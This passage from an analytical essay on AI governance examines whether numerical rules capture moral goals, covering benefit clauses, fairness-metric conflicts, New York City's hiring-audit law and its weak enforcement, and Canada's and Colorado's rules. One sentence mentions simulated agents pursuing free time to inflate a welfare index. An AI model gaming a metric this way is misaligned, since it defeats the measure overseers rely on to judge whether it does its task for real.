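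Meng reports almost perfect agreement among the scorers, which were three versions of the same kind of rule-based program with strict, moderate and loose settings. Their agreement shows that the procedure is repeatable but doesn't show that it measures real gaps. When Meng varied the weights of the four parts at random, an average of about 78% of the pairs of requirements kept their order. The gap scores had a correlation of only 0.395 with auditing language in other governance texts. Meng calls this result weak and exploratory, and with ten requirements it could easily arise by chance.

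### A firm that none of them reaches

The three approaches fill different gaps in a benefit clause:

| Open question | Payment formula | Job-loss trigger | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts? | Whoever the sharing rule names | Workers, or people claiming benefits | The people whom the assessors include |
| Which goods count? | Money | Jobs and income | Many, including health and the environment |
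| Better off than in what situation? | No comparison needed | Employment before the layoff, or a fixed rate | Often the situation before the system |
| How do harms offset gains? | Harms don't change the payment | Losses count, gains don't | Left to judgement |
| What must someone do? | Pay | Report, or pay benefits | Nothing |

An employer can still eliminate thousands of jobs without any of these measures requiring it to act. For example, an insurance company might introduce software that handles most claims and, over three years, not replace 20,000 clerks who retire or resign. If its annual profit reached $30 billion, it would still owe nothing under the Windfall Clause, because that is far below 0.1% of world output. It would file no layoff notice, because it had laid nobody off. Even if 20,000 people who would have taken those jobs were unemployed, they would add only about 0.01 percentage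 points to the national unemployment rate. A well-being assessment might show that school leavers in several towns had lost their usual way into office work, but the company would not have to act on it.

A legislature could cover this insurer with a rule that uses job losses to trigger an assessment. A large employer whose staff in one occupation fell by, say, 30% within three years would have to commission an outside assessment and pay a fixed sum per lost position towards training. Officials could check the fall against payroll records and wouldn't need to prove that AI caused it. The rule would also apply to firms that were losing customers, and some employers would change job titles to stay below 30%. The charge wouldn't depend on whether the insurer's customers were paying lower premiums, so legislators would have to decide that the lost positions justified it even if they were.

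## Do numbers capture the goal and change conduct? Evidence from fairness rules

Most of the remedies so far assume that an indicator can capture a moral goal and that putting a number in law changes what companies do. Fairness offers the best evidence on both assumptions. Researchers have devised more measures for it than for any other AI principle, and since July 2023 New York City has required some employers to publish a fairness figure for their hiring software. "Benefit to humanity" is broader and harder to measure, so the problems that arise with fairness will probably arise there too.

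### Many measures, few limits

Nearly half of the 791 measures that Rismani and colleagues collected concern fairness.

| Principle | Measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 367 | 46.4% |
| Transparency | 167 | 21.1% |
| Privacy | 112 | 14.2% |
| Trust | 84 | 10.6% |
| Seven others, including beneficence | 79 | About 10% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some measures belong to more than one principle.

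Only 213 of the measures (26.9%) had an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of the papers that gave one discussed what threshold would be appropriate. Most of the stated criteria concerned fairness and were based on parity, for example that two groups should have the same chance of getting a loan. Exact parity is rare in practice, so developers use rules of thumb. Criteria for transparency were even vaguer. One was that good explanations should be "sparse", which doesn't specify how much detail is too much.

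Researchers also tend to measure AI systems rather than their effects on people. Of the 367 fairness measures, 321 assess the model or its output. Such a measure could show that hiring software recommends men and women equally often, but not who was hired. Rismani and colleagues found no case where a measurement of one component had been traced to a harm that users later experienced. None of the papers discussed how to use its measure for long-term monitoring. The measures may still be sound, but nobody seems to have checked whether a better score leads to better treatment.

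The gap is widest for the effects that benefit clauses are about. The review classed 205 measures as signalling harm to society as a whole, and all of them concerned either lost information, such as decisions people can't understand, or environmental damage. None covered socio-economic or political harm. The review searched computing research, mostly from 2017 to 2023, so it would have missed economists' measures of income and employment.

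### Fair by one measure and unfair by another

Reasonable measures of fairness can conflict, so a legislature has to choose among them even when many are available. Suppose software recommends job applicants for interviews, and 1,000 people apply from each of two groups. Half of the applicants in group A would do the job well, compared with a fifth in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
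| Would do the job well | 500 | 200 |
| Would not do the job well | 500 | 800 |
| Recommended, and would do well | 400 | 160 |
| Recommended, but would not do well | 100 | 40 |

In both groups, 80% of the people the software recommends would do the job well, and it misses 20% of the good applicants, so the employer could reasonably call it even-handed. But an unsuitable applicant from group A has a 20% chance of an interview (100 of 500), while one from group B has a 5% chance (40 of 800).

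Better programming wouldn't necessarily remove the difference. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published an identity that connects the four quantities:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of a group that would do the job well.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of recommended people who would do it well.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of good applicants whom the software rejects.
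- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of unsuitable applicants whom the software recommends.

The identity follows from counting applicants. Multiplying p by (1 − FNR) gives the share of the group that the software recommends correctly. Multiplying that by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the share it recommends wrongly, and dividing by (1 − p) converts this to a share of the unsuitable applicants.

With a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2, the last two terms multiply to 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 for both groups. The first term is 0.5/0.5 = 1 for group A and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for group B, so the false-positive rates are 0.20 and 0.05. If base rates differ, groups with equal PPV and FNR must have different false-positive rates, unless the software makes no wrong recommendations or finds no good applicants.

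An employer could equalise the false-positive rates, but only by making the software worse in another way. To bring group A's rate down to 5% while keeping its recommendations 80% reliable, the software could recommend only 125 people from that group, of whom 100 would be good. It would then reject 400 of the group's 500 good applicants, instead of 100.

Chouldechova was writing about software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants in one Florida county who did not reoffend, the software had rated about 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with about 23% of white defendants. The software's maker replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups. ProPublica and the company were using different measures, and each could reasonably be called a measure of fairness.

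This rules out a law that demands equality on all three measures for groups with different base rates, but a legislature could still set numerical limits. It could require equality on one measure, allow a limited gap on several, or set the same limits for every group. For example, it could require that each group's false-positive and false-negative rates not exceed 20% and that at least 80% of recommendations for each group be sound. The software in the example would pass for both groups, although someone who objects to the fourfold difference in false positives would still call it unfair.

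Choosing between these options is a political decision. A law that requires fairness without specifying a measure leaves that decision to the developer, who can pick the measure on which the product does best.

The identity also takes the base rate as given, but employers usually don't know it. They see how well the people they hired perform, but not how the people they rejected would have done. The base rate may also reflect earlier unfairness, such as one group having had less access to training. A simpler measure compares how often each group is selected, which requires only a count of who applied and who was selected. The software in the example looks much worse by that measure, because it recommends 50% of group A and 20% of group B.

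### New York's ratio without a pass mark

New York City chose the simpler measure. Under its Local Law 144, an employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. NYC DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), defines the central figure:

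impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply for a job, and the software selects 120 of the men and 66 of the women for interview. The selection rates are 30% and 22%, so the women's impact ratio is 22/30, or 0.73. The auditor must repeat the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of race and sex.

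US agencies have had a threshold for this ratio since 1978. Under the four-fifths guideline, they generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. To meet the guideline, the software in the example would have had to select at least 72 women, six more than it did. The guideline is a rule of thumb, so an employer below 0.8 has not necessarily broken the law, and one above it can still lose a discrimination case.

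New York copied the calculation but set no acceptance threshold, although its law has an indicator, an addressee and a sanction for failing to publish. In one of the sample audits in the department's rule, Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33 on a "culture fit" score, and the rule doesn't require the employer to respond. NYC DCWP's *DCWP AEDT FAQ* confirms that the law requires no specific action after a bad result, although other discrimination laws still apply. NYC DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* lists a missing audit, summary or notice as grounds for complaining to the city, but not a low ratio.

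The ratio can also fail to reflect how an employer uses the software. If a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio is 1.0, which means parity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and these are 16 men and 4 women, women's chance of an interview is a quarter of men's.

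One person's score in a small group can also change the ratios of other groups. In the "culture fit" example, one of the two groups that share the highest scoring rate has only four members, three of whom scored above the median. If the fourth had too, the top rate would have risen from 75% to 100%, and nearly every other group's ratio would have fallen by about a quarter. The rule lets auditors exclude groups that make up less than 2% of the data, but four people out of 168 are just above that limit.

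### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) provides the best early evidence on compliance. In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched employers' websites for up to 30 minutes each, as a determined job seeker might. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both. The sample leaned towards firms that hire Cornell graduates, so rates may differ elsewhere in the job market.

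A missing report doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer does one of the following:

- relies on its score alone
- gives the score more weight than any other criterion
- uses the score to overrule other conclusions, including those of a person

Two employers using identical software could have different duties, depending on how they describe their own decisions. The law firm Fisher Phillips points out that an employer can stay outside the law by giving human managers the main role. Of the 26 firms that replied to questions from Wright and colleagues, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Outsiders can't check such claims, so they can count the employers that comply but not those that should have complied and didn't. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

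The published results also look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, possibly most, fall below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it. One employer posted an audit with low ratios for two groups and later removed it, but Wright and colleagues could not establish why.

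An employer with a bad result has a reason to keep it private, because publishing it gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a federal discrimination case can cost far more. The threat of a federal case may be weakening, however. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports a June 2026 federal memo arguing that enforcement against disparate impact, the kind of discrimination the ratio measures, contradicts the civil rights law it is meant to enforce.

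### What the published audits contain

A later, larger collection of audits looks less favourable to the software. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is easier to reconcile with the nine low ratios out of 386 than it seems, because a full audit can contain 23 ratios (for two sexes, seven racial and ethnic groups and fourteen combinations), and one low ratio is enough to put an audit in the 53%.

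In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and a few audits lacked this information for most applicants. Missing data can change the ratio considerably. Suppose 45 of 100 women and 50% of men advance, a ratio of 0.9, and another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and none advanced, the women's rate would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would fall to 0.6.

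Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits that gave enough information. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That case is unrealistic because it assigns all the missing applicants to whichever group is being examined. If the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest, 28% of the ratios could still have been below 0.8.

Some audits revealed almost nothing about the software. The law allows "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants, and one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores will usually show little bias, no matter how the software treats real people. Employers may also pool their data with data from other firms that use the same tool, so a reader often can't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it.

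Auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison when calculating impact ratios. A ratio can't exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest rate, but 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, generally because of this disagreement. A legislature that put a 0.8 threshold into the law would have to settle this first, since changing the comparison group can turn a failure into a pass.

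### One problem or seventeen

The city did little to find employers that had broken the rules. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The department relied on complaints, but when the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% were misrouted and never reached the department. The department had found one problem when it reviewed the audits posted by 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material.

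The department had a workbook for these reviews and could have asked the city's technology office for help, but it used neither. It has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the software. Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, expect stronger enforcement as a result. Their firm sells the audits the law requires and would gain from that.

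As of mid-2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law. The department has since become more active in general. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale dated 17 November, describes more funding, more staff and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who brought an enforcement-minded approach from the Federal Trade Commission. The department also enforces many other consumer and workplace laws, so it is unclear how much of this effort will go into hiring software.

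Some employers changed their behaviour without any enforcement. According to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), some stopped using the tools altogether. One firm told Wright and colleagues that it used such software elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because the law does not require audits of the human recruiters who took over.

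### A score in Canada and an open duty in Colorado

Canada's directive on automated decisions uses a numerical score for a different purpose, to set a federal agency's duties before it deploys a system. The score comes from a questionnaire, called an algorithmic impact assessment, which covers topics such as the people affected and how easily the agency could reverse a mistake. Each impact level covers a range of scores, given here as percentages of the maximum.

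| Score | Impact level | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | I | The system |
| 26–50% | II | The system |
| 51–75% | III | A person |
| 76–100% | IV | A person |

Unlike New York's ratio, Canada's score triggers several duties, including outside review and, at the highest level, approval from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration. But the agency scores itself, and if its answers about precautions earn at least 80% of the available points, the directive takes 15% off the impact score. A system at 55% would drop below 50%, from level III to level II, and could then make final decisions without a person. This rewards agencies for taking precautions, but it also gives an agency near a boundary a reason to describe them generously.

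In *Risky Analysis*, a review of AI governance tools from around the world, Kaye and Dixon (2023) discuss self-assessments, including Canada's score. They warn that such tools can create false confidence unless someone evaluates them. For example, a high score on Canada's questionnaire may reflect a harmful system or a cautious official's answers.

In April 2024 Joanna Redden of Western University published a database of about 300 automated tools, nearly all of them federal. At the time, the government's public register held only 18 assessments under the directive. The government replied that many of the tools didn't need one because the directive covers only systems that help make administrative decisions. This may be right, but, as with New York's law, readers of the register can't tell which of the missing assessments an agency should have done.

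Colorado's 2024 AI Act used open wording instead. It would have required companies that build or use AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take "reasonable care" to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It set thresholds for coverage, including lighter duties for some employers with fewer than 50 staff, but did not specify how to measure discrimination or what result would comply. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect, so it provides no evidence on whether a duty of reasonable care changes conduct. Its replacement does suggest that leaving out a numerical limit is not enough to make an AI law acceptable to the companies it would bind.

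### What critics and defenders of numbers conclude

Critics of numerical rules say New York's experience confirms that firms will avoid such rules if they can. Employers decided for themselves whether the law covered them, hired their own auditors and could withhold bad results at little risk. The published ratios may therefore come mostly from firms with better results. A minimum passing ratio would have increased avoidance, because an employer with a ratio of 0.6 would have had even more reason to claim that a human makes the decisions.

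Defenders reply that the number made it possible to count failures. The city's rule lists what each posting must contain, so the comptroller's staff could review the same 32 companies as the department and reach a different total, which anyone can now check. Outsiders had more trouble judging whether AI companies kept their voluntary commitments to the White House, because the wording often left it unclear what would count as keeping them. Gerchick and colleagues could calculate how much the missing data mattered only because the law made employers publish the figures.

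The defenders are right about the employers that published something, but the critics are right about the rest. We can't learn from New York's law whether acceptance thresholds work, because it doesn't set any. It required employers to measure and disclose, but enforcement was weak and employers could interpret the definition of coverage for themselves.

Wright and colleagues would define the tools by their purpose, so that the law covers any software that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer claims to use it. They also suggest adding a minimum impact ratio, "even if that floor is fundamentally arbitrary and blunt". A firm definition of coverage should come first, because without one a minimum would mostly reward employers for claiming an exemption.

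A minimum would also encourage gaming, much as the simulated agents pursued free time to raise Kandasamy's welfare index. Suppose an employer sets its software to pass 90% of men and 85% of women, a ratio of 0.94. Recruiters then hire 10% of the men and 5% of the women who pass. The software easily passes its audit, but overall only 9% of the men and 4.25% of the women get a job, a ratio of 0.47.

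A pollution experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that the effect of a legal limit depends on how auditors are chosen, paid and checked. Factories there already had emission limits and paid private auditors to check their compliance. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan reported in 2013 that these auditors systematically recorded emissions just below the limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers had auditors assigned by lot, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Both groups of factories had the same limit, so the change in auditing caused the reduction. Pollution is easier to measure than fairness, but New York's employers also choose and pay their auditors.

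### A study that could settle it

A study in New York would have to vary two things separately: who decides whether the law covers an employer, and whether the ratio has a minimum.

| | Publish the ratio | Publish it and reach at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The employer decides whether it is covered | The present law | Would show whether a minimum drives employers to claim exemption |
| The city decides, by the software's purpose | Would show how many employers the present definition lets out | Would show whether a minimum changes hiring |

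The city could introduce the new rules in stages and draw lots to decide which employers go first. It should assign auditors to all employers in the same way, or the results would mix the effect of the rules with the effect of the auditors.

To judge success, the researchers could send employers pairs of applications that differ only in a name suggesting the applicant's race or sex, and compare how often each gets a reply. They should not use the published ratio, because employers can improve it without treating anyone differently. The researchers would also need hiring records, since an employer could reply to everyone and still hire as before. The study would have to be large. Reliably detecting a difference between reply rates of 10% and 8% takes about 3,200 applications from each group, and establishing that a rule has narrowed the gap takes more.

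If many more audits appeared once the city decided who was covered, the critics would be right that New York's definition was letting firms avoid them. If the gap in replies and hiring stayed the same despite those audits, publishing a number would not have been enough to change conduct. If the gap narrowed only where employers also had to reach 0.8, that would be good evidence for acceptance thresholds. If the ratios rose above 0.8 while the gap stayed the same, employers would have learned to pass the audit without hiring more fairly.
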